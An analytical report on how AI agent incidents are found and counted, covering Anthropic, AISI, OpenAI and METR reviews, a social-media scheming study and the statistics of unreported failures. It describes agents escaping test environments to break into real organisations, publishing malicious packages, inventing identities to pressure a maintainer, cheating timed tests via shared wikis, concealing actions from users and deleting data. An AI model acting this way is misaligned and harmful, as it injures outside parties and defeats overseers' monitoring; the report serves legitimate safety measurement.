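Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which it could have done so. By 24 July they had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation.

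Six runs in 141,006 is about four per 100,000, a rate for cybersecurity exercises in which Claude's task was to break into something, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. All six runs involved test environments from one outside partner, where a misunderstanding had left an internet connection open. The post doesn't include the number of runs that had the same fault. If 1,000 did, the rate among those runs would be six in 1,000, about 140 times as high.

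The incidents had real effects. In one, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

Three is a minimum, because the review covered only cybersecurity evaluations. It missed the false tip that an Anthropic model had sent to police in Philadelphia five days before the review began. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later acknowledged their incidents had gone further than they first said.

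The UK's AISI examined far fewer runs and found incidents in a much larger share of them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. On 28 July, a security alert about unusual outgoing data led staff to one run in which an agent had acted against a real software project. They then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, and found nine more, for a total of 10 in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

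AISI counted 19 actions in those 10 runs but says they were not separate incidents. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The rate of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, doesn't apply to agents in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the intended task. These conditions don't arise when, for example, an office worker asks an agent to arrange a meeting.

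The 8% is an average across models whose rates differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs, the overall figure would probably have been higher without any model behaving differently.

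The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 122 runs therefore provide less information than 122 independent trials would. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. It is auditing its past evaluations for cases it may have missed.

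AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, partly because AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases in which Claude gained access to an organisation's real systems. AISI might have found no incidents by Anthropic's standard.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI has searched a much larger set of more ordinary work. IT Brief UK reports that over five months OpenAI used an automated monitor to check tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work) from its internal coding agents. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

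Even if there were only 10 million trajectories in total, there was at most about one moderate alert per 10,000, and the rate would be lower without the red-teaming. An alert is also only a candidate incident until somebody reviews it.

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This is direct evidence that, within one company, an active search finds cases that passive reporting misses. It is weaker evidence that the monitor finds everything, because employee reports can't show how well it detects problems too subtle for employees to notice.

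The low rate also applies only to OpenAI's internal coding work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, where the task encouraged them to look for ways into other systems.

### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In June 2026 it contained 44, from three kinds of source:

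- METR's own evaluations supplied 18.
- Public documents supplied 24. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are reports that accompany new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post.
- Companies taking part in METR's assessment of early 2026 shared two anonymously.

These numbers don't show how often such incidents occur. METR found more than 100 solutions in its evaluations that it judged to be cheating, and chose the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. If it had included them all, the catalogue would have had more than 126 entries. The large number of Anthropic cases may reflect how much Anthropic publishes. A developer that described none of its agents' failures would have no entries in this part of the catalogue.

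METR grades each incident by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it tried to conceal. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents if developers applied it.

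That is somewhat encouraging, but if an agent had successfully erased the evidence, METR would probably have had no incident to list. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

### Searching what people post

The largest published collection comes from social media. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for cases that users of AI systems had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and AISI funded the work. They narrowed down the posts in four steps:

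1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI alongside a word for misbehaviour or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5.
4. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

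This active search can find a case that no journalist covered, but only if somebody noticed the behaviour and chose to post about it.

The researchers define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of a system's users or developers. Their count also includes cases that involved covert behavior or conflicting goals, but not both. It includes chatbots too. Grok, for example, repeatedly told a user over several months that it had passed his edits to a review team that didn't exist.

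The count depends heavily on the cut-off score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more. The highest score, an 8, went to an incident in which an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the maintainer who rejected it.

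Some of the 698 may be false alarms. The researchers tested their classifier on 52 posts, and it matched the reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers matched each other. But 52 posts are too few to detect small error rates, which matter when almost every post is irrelevant. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 1,000 irrelevant posts, it would add about 180 false reports to the 895.

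Merging duplicates was also difficult. The researchers combined 112 posts about Summer Yue's emails into one incident, but counted five posts about Replit as five incidents. Two of these describe the deletion of the same production database, apparently the one deleted in July 2025, before the study period. Another two describe the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. A few double counts make little difference to a total of 698, but there may be more, because the researchers manually checked only groups of three or more posts.

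The number of incidents the study found rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. If incidents had grown at the same rate as those posts, the last month would have had about 111. On this measure, growth in posting explains less than a fifth of the increase. The study's regression estimates imply that incidents grew about 27% a month after adjusting for posting volume, compared with 47% before the adjustment.

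So more posting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but these adjustments don't rule out a change in reporting. People may have begun to post clearer evidence, especially as more of them used coding agents, whose actions are easy to screenshot. Use of agents may also have grown quickly, since OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the period. Incidents per screened post nearly tripled. If use of agents tripled too, that could explain the whole rise without agents becoming more likely to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate these explanations, because they don't know how many interactions took place.

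Other outsiders have searched for traces that agents left online. In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then kept finding more sites like it, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that researchers traced OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July. Nobody can calculate a rate from these finds, because there is no list of all the sites that agents might have used. But the finds show that even an agent's public actions can go unrecognised for months.

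### Tens of thousands of incidents

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That would be many times the total of every AI incident database, but the figures are not comparable.

The figure of tens of thousands of incidents comes from unnamed sources, according to News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays the Axios report. The figure covers any step by a model that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts to get around a safeguard. Some cases come from red-teaming and others from real-world use. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

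Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* points out that AI companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low failure rate can produce very many incidents. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of adversarial tests, where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 20,000 escape attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. That is a lot of adversarial testing, but far fewer runs than the tens of millions of trajectories that OpenAI's monitor checked in five months.

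The reports don't explain what counts as one incident. If each agent counts separately, the Hugging Face attack alone would contribute about 700. The total may also change as investigators work through the records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on how hard it is to make sense of "petabytes of agent activity logs". For now, "tens of thousands" is a count of cases awaiting review, and it can't be converted into an incident rate because the total number of runs is unknown.

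### How the finds compare with the databases

The table sets out what each search examined and whether its results support a rate.

| Search | What it examined | What counted | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 141,006 test runs | Access to a real organisation's systems | 3 incidents in 6 runs | 4 runs per 100,000, in these tests |
| AISI | 122 test runs | Unsanctioned action against outsiders | 19 actions in 10 runs | 8% of runs, in this test |
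| OpenAI, via IT Brief UK | Tens of millions of internal coding trajectories | Moderate-severity alert | About 1,000 | At most about 1 per 10,000 |
| METR | Its own evaluations, public documents and company reports | Steps clearly against the user's intention | 44 | None |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 3.4 million posts on X | Evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 698 | None |
| Axios, via A News | Unknown | Any problematic step | Tens of thousands | None |

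The AI Incident Database has three records of Anthropic's break-ins only because Anthropic searched for the break-ins and published the results. The database has one record of AISI's tests, with four reports attached. One record is reasonable, since AISI itself sees the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, but the database's totals don't show that 10 runs were involved.

The gap is much wider for incidents that people posted on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the 698 they found. Judging by its roundups, the database added roughly 180 records in the same five months. Even if all of these had concerned misbehaving AI systems rather than deepfakes or scams, they would equal only about a quarter of the study's total. The OECD's monitor has one entry for the whole study, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause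 Real-World Harm* (2026).

Much of this gap comes from the AI Incident Database's admission rules, which would also exclude most of OpenAI's alerts and the cheating in METR's evaluations.

Data deletions make a fairer comparison, because the loss is real and the database accepts such cases. It has records of several deletions that drew multiple posts, including Summer Yue's emails (112 posts), the production infrastructure that Claude Code destroyed (eight) and the drive that Google's Antigravity erased (seven). Shaffer Shane and colleagues also list six separate cases of Claude deleting data, each known from one post. In one, it deleted user accounts without asking for confirmation. None of the six matches any of the seven deletion records described earlier. The number of cases is small, but it suggests that a deletion is more likely to get a record when more people share the story.

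### The case for a less alarming reading

Some critics think these searches make agents look more dangerous than they are. Bordoloi, a columnist, argues that the social media study makes its case through its language rather than its data. He has a point about the word "scheming", since Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions could explain many of the most damaging cases. They also concede that most of the harms were minor or easy to reverse. Still, a user who loses files is harmed whether the agent was scheming or confused. The figure of 698 is probably far too high as a count of schemes, but it is more useful as a rough count of complaints about AI systems doing things their users didn't want.

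Another objection is that the most dramatic cases happened in tests. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had relaxed their models' safeguards, and quotes experts who blame preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Anthropic likewise describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. This is a good reason not to apply the rates to public products. But Claude broke into real organisations, and an incident database records harm whether the fault lay in the model or in the test setup.

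Security specialists told Axios, in *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), that agents going beyond their test environments was not new. They were surprised that AI companies were only now experiencing it and had lacked the controls to see it as it happened. If they are right, the cases disclosed in the summer of 2026 are less of a turning point than the headlines suggested. Earlier escapes would also have been common enough to seem routine to the people who saw them, while leaving few traces in the public databases.

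## When the absence of reports is evidence of rarity

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is the better-known of two contradictory slogans about missing evidence. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) applies it to doctors who conclude that two treatments work equally well because a trial found no statistically significant difference. One such trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. Even if one treatment was better by a margin that mattered to patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result. The researchers still declared the treatments equally effective.

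The opposite slogan is that absence of evidence is always evidence of absence. *The Bayes Who Wasn't There*, a blog post, quotes an argument for it by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI. If a news report about an agent deleting a database would make you think such deletions were more common, then the lack of a report has to make you think they are less common, if only slightly. This is because your present estimate is a weighted average of the estimates you would have with and without the report, so if one is higher than the average, the other must be lower. Yudkowsky adds that the evidence can be very weak, because some causes rarely leave a sign.

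Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, works out when the absence of evidence is evidence of absence. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left some. But if a friend staying in the cabin covers up all the tracks, the snow looks the same whether or not a bear came, so you can't infer anything from it. You also can't infer anything if you never look outside. Both exceptions apply to AI agents. If an agent erases its own logs, or a company never examines its agents' work, the absence of incident reports is not evidence that incidents are rare.

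Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts this in numbers. For an agent failure that is either rare or common, it gives:

odds of "rare" after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if rare ÷ chance of silence if common)

The philosopher Elliott Sober, who has applied this kind of reasoning to gaps in the fossil record, measures the strength of evidence by the ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio. In another of his examples, a net with wide holes catches no small fish whether or not the lake is full of them, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

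The trial of 100 patients had a 95% chance of finding nothing significant if the treatments really differed, and about the same chance if they were identical, because by convention one trial in 20 of identical treatments gives a significant result by luck. Finding nothing significant was therefore almost no evidence that the treatments were identical. Yudkowsky's slogan that absence of evidence is evidence of absence is correct whenever a common failure would produce more reports than a rare one, but the likelihood ratio may be so close to 1 that the absence of reports has no practical value.

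### A worked example

Suppose a failure is "rare" if we expect one case a year and "common" if we expect 100, and a year passes with no reports. The expected number of reports, m, is the expected number of cases multiplied by the reporting probability, which is the chance that a case gets through every step of the reporting chain. If cases happen independently, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of getting none is e<sup>−m</sup>, where e is about 2.718.

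The table shows how far the silence should move someone who began with even odds.

| Reporting probability | Expected reports if common | Chance of silence if rare | Chance of silence if common | Probability of "rare" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 60.7% | Practically zero | Practically 100% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 95.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 98.0% | 13.5% | 88% |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 99.5% | 60.7% | 62% |
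| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 99.95% | 95.1% | 51% |

If half of all cases reach the database, a year without reports is decisive evidence that cases are rare. If only one in 200 does, a year without reports raises the probability of "rare" from 50% to just 62%. Someone who began by thinking "common" three times as likely as "rare" would go from 25% to 35% on "rare", and would still think "common" more likely.

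Even if each case has only a 5% chance of being reported, 100 cases should produce an average of five reports, so finding none is convincing evidence that the failure is rarer than that. The strength of this evidence depends on how many reports a common failure would be expected to produce. If the expected number is three or more, the chance of finding none is at most 5%.

### The case for trusting the silence

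Geer (2015) writes that when computer-security specialists warn of a "digital Pearl Harbor", members of the public answer that "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now", and that each day without one makes it more likely that it never will.

The absence of reports is better evidence of rarity than specialists sometimes admit, especially for AI agents, which people run many millions of times. Their failures can come to light because journalists like stories about AI going wrong, users post screenshots, and agents often leave detailed logs. If one run in 1,000 went badly wrong, 10 million runs would produce 10,000 failures. Even if only one failure in 1,000 reached a database, we should expect 10 reports, and the chance of getting none would be about one in 22,000. An empty category can therefore rule out a very high failure rate even when very few failures are reported.

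An empty category can't rule out a moderate failure rate. If one run in 100,000 went badly wrong, 10 million runs would produce 100 failures. If one failure in 1,000 were reported, the expected number of reports would be 0.1, and the category would have about a 90% chance of being empty. Anyone who says that a serious problem would have been reported by now needs to specify how many cases would make it serious and what share of them would be reported.

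### An upper limit on what went unreported

Choosing between "rare" and "common" leaves out the frequencies in between. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, recommend asking which values are compatible with the data. They cite a study that concluded that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections, although its results were compatible with an 18-percentage-point reduction in risk.

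To show that a harm is rare, an incident database would have to give an upper limit on how often it occurs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that, because so many harms go unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. For an empty category, that lower bound is zero, which is true however common the harm is.

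Medicine has a simple formula for the upper limit, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If an event happens to none of n patients, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who claim that their operations have no complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can exclude a complication rate above 5%, but not a rate of 4%.

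The rule is easy to derive for agents. Let N be the exposure (the number of runs), r the rate of failures per run and p the reporting probability:

1. The expected number of failures is Nr, and the expected number of reports is Nrp.
2. The chance of no reports is e<sup>−Nrp</sup>.
3. This chance falls to 5% when Nrp is about 3, since e<sup>−3</sup> is 0.0498.
4. Any rate above 3/(Np) would therefore have produced at least one report more than 95% of the time, so we take 3/(Np) as the upper limit.

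If every failure becomes known, p is 1 and the formula is the same as the doctors' rule. If only one failure in ten becomes known, the limit is ten times as high. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents has produced no real alerts at the highest level, which covers coherent scheming. The table applies the formula to that result, assuming 10 million runs and three possible chances that the monitor would catch such a case.

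| Chance that the monitor catches a case | Upper limit on cases | Upper limit per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 300 |

A count of zero scheming incidents would be very reassuring if the monitor were certain to detect any that occurred. But scheming includes trying to avoid detection, so nobody should assume that certainty.

If a category is empty, there could still have been up to 3/p cases, where p is the chance that a case gets reported. More runs without a report lower the possible rate of cases but not the possible number. If reporting takes six steps and half of all cases get through each one, p is 1/64, and an empty category is compatible with up to 192 cases. If four in five get through each step, the limit is about 11.

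Even when searchers examine every run, a small number of runs can't rule out a fairly high rate. In AISI's cybersecurity challenge, five models took no unsanctioned action against outsiders in a combined 44 runs. The rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at about 7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such action in one of its 35 runs, and a group of models with the same rate would have had a 28% chance of taking none in 44 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and a group with that rate would have had a chance of about one in 30,000. The result is therefore good evidence that the five models, as a group, had a lower rate than Mythos 5, but it doesn't show that their rate was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These figures assume that the runs were independent, which wasn't entirely true.

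### An upper limit is not an estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the rule of three ignores too much of what is already known. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which a dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's risk, 12 times the risk of the old one. Few doctors would take that figure seriously, because they already know something about the risks of such dyes.

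Winkler and colleagues therefore begin with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what someone believed before seeing the data. Its average is the old dye's risk, and it gives a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is less than five times as high. Combining this prior with the data from the same 167 patients gives an upper limit of 0.11% and an average of 0.022%. When they try priors with the same average but different strengths, the limit varies substantially but never exceeds 0.4%.

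Their result also depends heavily on the prior. If the new dye were as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of 167 patients would react. A clean record is thus very weak evidence that the new dye is safer, yet the average estimate of its risk drops to a seventh of its starting value because the prior puts most of its probability on risks very close to zero. An analyst who expects agents to be safe could get a similarly comforting figure from an empty category without making any arithmetic errors.

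They also warn against treating the upper limit as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% using the researchers' best estimate, so overstating the risk of a false alarm understated the risk that she was ill. Similarly, if a company wants to know whether an agent or an intruder deleted its files, using the upper limit for agent errors will make an intruder look less likely than it should.

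### Reports cannot separate the rate from the reporting

The rate of failures and the reporting probability enter the formula only as a product. Three very different situations, each with 10 million runs, therefore give the same result:

| Failures per million runs | Reporting probability | Expected failures | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 200 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 2 |

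The three situations have the same average number of reports and the same chance of any given number of reports, including a 13.5% chance of none. Statisticians call such quantities non-identifiable, meaning that we can't tell them apart with any amount of this kind of data. With ten more years of reports, we could estimate the product very precisely and still not know which row we were in.

Careful editing doesn't provide an estimate of p either. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates when they built the Agent Incident Registry, but they reject using these as a measure of how complete the registry is, because their sources overlap and they didn't sample them at random. Finding one event in five places shows that it was well publicised, but gives no information about events that nobody disclosed. Estimating p requires other information, such as deliberate searches or comparisons between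 independent lists.

Suppose an analyst doesn't know p but thinks that 0.5 and 0.005 are equally likely. With one expected failure for "rare", 100 for "common" and even odds between them, there are four equally likely combinations at the start. A silent year changes them as follows:

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, good reporting | 25% | 27% |
| Rare, poor reporting | 25% | 45% |
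| Common, good reporting | 25% | Practically 0% |
| Common, poor reporting | 25% | 27% |

In this example, the absence of reports rules out only the possibility that failures are common and people report them. It supports rare failures and poor reporting equally, raising the probability of each from 50% to 73%.

Putting the average value of p into the formula would hide this. In this example, p is either 0.5 or 0.005. If it is 0.005, an absence of reports is unsurprising even after 100 failures, and that possibility accounts for most of the remaining doubt about whether failures are rare. At the average of about 0.25, 100 failures would produce about 25 reports, so an absence of reports would wrongly appear to be overwhelming evidence of rarity.

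A new discovery can also make an earlier absence of reports weaker evidence of rarity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 raised its rating of misalignment risk, citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Learning that break-ins went unnoticed for months is evidence about p, the reporting probability, although The Next Web reads the change in rating as reflecting uncertainty rather than new evidence. If someone had assumed that p was 0.05 and now thinks 0.005 more realistic, the upper limit for every empty category rises from 60 cases to 600.

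### Few incidents or good defences?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. In 2026, practitioners put prompt injection first for the third time running, although relatively few incidents of it had been recorded (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). According to the security vendor Invicti, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incident records alone.

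OWASP gave the incident data a quarter of the weight in the ranking. According to ReversingLabs, another security vendor, the reasoning was that a quarter is enough to move a risk up or down a tier when the evidence clearly conflicts with opinion, but too little for imperfect data to change the whole list. This is a sensible compromise, though OWASP chose the weight by judgement rather than by estimating how many prompt injections go unreported.

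OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Security teams know about prompt injection and work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti concludes that the count reflects spending on defence and not a shrinking risk. But if the defences work, successful attacks are uncommon, and the database accurately reflects how much harm is happening now. It would be a poor guide only to what would happen if companies relaxed their defences. The count would be just as low if attacks succeeded and companies kept quiet, and then the database would be wrong about current harm as well.

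A count of blocked attacks would help to show whether incidents are few because defences work or because the danger is small, but Kumar and colleagues observe that sources seldom report safeguards that held. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how people halt AI harms, finds the same gap in the AI Incident Database, where a quiet intervention that averts harm is less likely to produce a record. Without such figures, anyone could credit defences for a low count, even when the danger is small. The vendors that make this argument also benefit if customers think the danger is large.

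### Late reports and clustered failures

The formula for the upper limit assumes that any report would already have arrived. Suppose 10 million runs take place evenly over 90 days, and every failure becomes public 70 days after it happens, the median delay in Manifold's ledger. On the last day, only failures from the first 20 days can be public. The absence of reports is then evidence about only 2.2 million or so runs, and the upper limit for the whole period is 13 or 14 failures instead of three.

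Growth in use makes reporting delays matter more, because a larger share of runs are recent. The last 70 days of a year account for 19% of its runs if use is steady, but 31% if use doubles every six months. A claim based on a lack of reports should therefore give the last day the failures could have happened and the day someone searched for reports of them. Stephens similarly points out that a lack of bear tracks from the past week is evidence only about the past week.

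The formula also assumes that failures happen independently, but one faulty update can make thousands of copies of an agent fail in the same way. Suppose we expect 100 failures and each has a 5% chance of being reported. If the failures are independent, the chance of no reports is 0.7%. Now suppose they come in batches of 50, with two batches expected, and the company reports either all of a batch or none of it. The expected number of failures and the chance of reporting each one are unchanged, but the chance of no reports is now 90%.

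This case is deliberately extreme, because customers in the same batch may notice the fault separately. If each of the 50 failures has its own 5% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report from a batch is 92%. The overall chance of no reports is then 16%, well below 90% but still more than 20 times the figure for independent failures. When failures cluster, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the number of batches, and a single unreported batch can contain many failures.

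The Agent Incident Registry gives some idea of how strongly real records cluster. Kumar and colleagues calculate a range of 20% to 29% for the share of realized harm in their main set if the 336 records are independent. Allowing for records that come from the same website widens the range to 15% to 38%, about as wide as 50 independent records would give. They say even this range may be too narrow, because records on different websites can come from the same campaign or research team.

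According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. If one has no reports of a type of incident, finding none in the other adds little evidence that the type is rare.

### Severity and misfiling

Using one reporting probability for all failures is misleading when severe failures are much easier to notice than minor ones. Suppose agents cause 10 severe failures, each with a 50% chance of being reported, and 990 minor ones, each with a 0.1% chance. We should expect five reports of severe failures and about one of a minor failure. Severe failures would then make up about 83% of the expected reports, even though they are only 1% of all failures.

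If no reports arrive, the upper limit is six severe failures but 3,000 minor ones. Because severe failures are better reported, their limit can also lower the limit on minor ones, provided we know the ratio between the two. If severe failures made up 1% of the total, for example, a limit of six would imply a limit of 600 failures overall, far fewer than 3,000. For agents, though, nobody knows the ratio, and it may not be stable. A rule that agents must ask before deleting anything could prevent most severe failures while leaving misdirected emails as common as before.

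A larger loss gives people more reason to complain if they can see that they were harmed. But if only the company can see the harm, a larger loss also increases its legal risk and may make it more inclined to keep the incident quiet, so greater severity doesn't always make a report more likely.

Misfiling has a similar effect to under-reporting. If a classifier puts four in five records of a certain failure under another label, the reporting probability for the category falls to a fifth of what it was, and the upper limit becomes five times as high. Misfiling can also add records to a category. If a classifier wrongly put 0.5% of the AI Incident Database's 988 MIT-labelled records into the nearly empty system-safety categories, that alone would account for about five of the eight records there. Neither a few entries nor an empty category is enough to prove whether a failure happens.

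Researchers can still check misfiled records, unlike missing reports. A researcher could draw 300 records at random from the other categories and read them. If none belonged in the empty category, then by the rule of three, at most about 1% of the records in those other categories would belong there. This estimate needs no correction for under-reporting, because the researcher sees every record in the sample, but it applies only to events already in the database.

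### When the agents change

Geer's quiet days are reassuring only if future days resemble past ones. Under the rule of three, doubling the number of runs with no reported incident halves the upper limit on the incident rate, as long as the new runs involve similar agents doing similar work. But developers release new models every few months, and companies give agents longer tasks and wider access.

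Suppose people have run agents 10 million times without a report, but only 200,000 of those runs used the newest model. At a reporting probability of 0.01, the upper limit is 30 failures per million runs for all agents together, but 1,500 per million for the newest model alone. Using the lower figure for the new model assumes that it is as safe as its predecessors. It may well be safer, but we can't infer that from their record.

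People hardly used AI agents in some of the years without reports. *The Law of Stop* analyses incidents from the AI Incident Database with a median date in 2024, so about half had happened by then, before many of today's agents existed. If a researcher searches the whole database for a new kind of agent failure and finds nothing, only the years in which people used such agents count towards N, however many years the database covers.

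In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* used artificial scenarios to test whether a model would act against its company's interests. Anthropic said it was "not aware of instances" of this in real deployments of its own or other companies' models. It didn't offer this as proof of safety, and said it wanted to find such risks before they appeared in the real world. The break-ins of 2026 were a different kind of failure, so they don't refute the statement. But the statement is weak evidence about agents in late 2026, because in June 2025 few companies were looking for this kind of behaviour and agents had less freedom then.

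### Which silences are informative

The last table applies the 3/p limit to five kinds of event. The reporting probabilities are guesses, chosen only to show how widely the limits vary.

| Event with no reports | Assumed reporting probability | Upper limit on events |
|---|---|---|
| An agent closes a major airport for a day | 0.9 | 3 |
| An agent deletes a company's production database | 0.1 | 30 |
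| An agent enters an outside server, reads files and leaves | 0.02 | 150 |
| An agent sends a contract to the wrong client | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| An agent does harm and removes every trace of its part in it | 0 | None |

The absence of reports of an agent closing an airport is strong evidence that such closures are rare. Thousands of passengers would know about a closure within minutes, and investigators would look for the cause. They might fail to trace it to an agent, or the airport might not publish what they found, in which case 0.9 is too high. Even then, agents can't have caused more closures than the total, which is public. Misdirected contracts have no known upper limit of this kind, because nobody knows how many contracts people and agents send to the wrong client.

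Some harms don't fit the table because they never take the form of an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, points out that incident reports favour sudden, visible and socially alarming harms. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion, rarely produce a specific occurrence that a journalist or regulator could report. An agent that slightly underpays thousands of refunds causes the same kind of gradual harm. Unless somebody adds up the refunds, we should expect an empty category whether the agent underpays ten customers or ten thousand.

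## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

An empty category is compatible with up to 3/p incidents, where p is the reporting probability, so this limit is only as accurate as the estimate of p. Reports alone aren't enough to estimate p. Researchers in medicine and aviation have the same problem, and they usually estimate the reporting rate by finding some of the events another way and checking how many of them are also in the reporting system.

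### Checking reports against a thorough search

Many countries have a scheme to which doctors can report suspected side effects of drugs. To estimate how many the scheme misses, researchers monitor a group of patients intensively, for example by reading all their notes, and count how many of the reactions they find were reported to it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected studies of this kind from hospitals and general practices. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, or about one report for every 17 reactions. Because 94% is a median, about half the studies found a rate at least that high. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes the rate as "as high as 94%", which makes it sound like a maximum.

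The 94% is not a reliable estimate for AI agents, because reporting varies so much even within medicine. The table shows three results that *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites.

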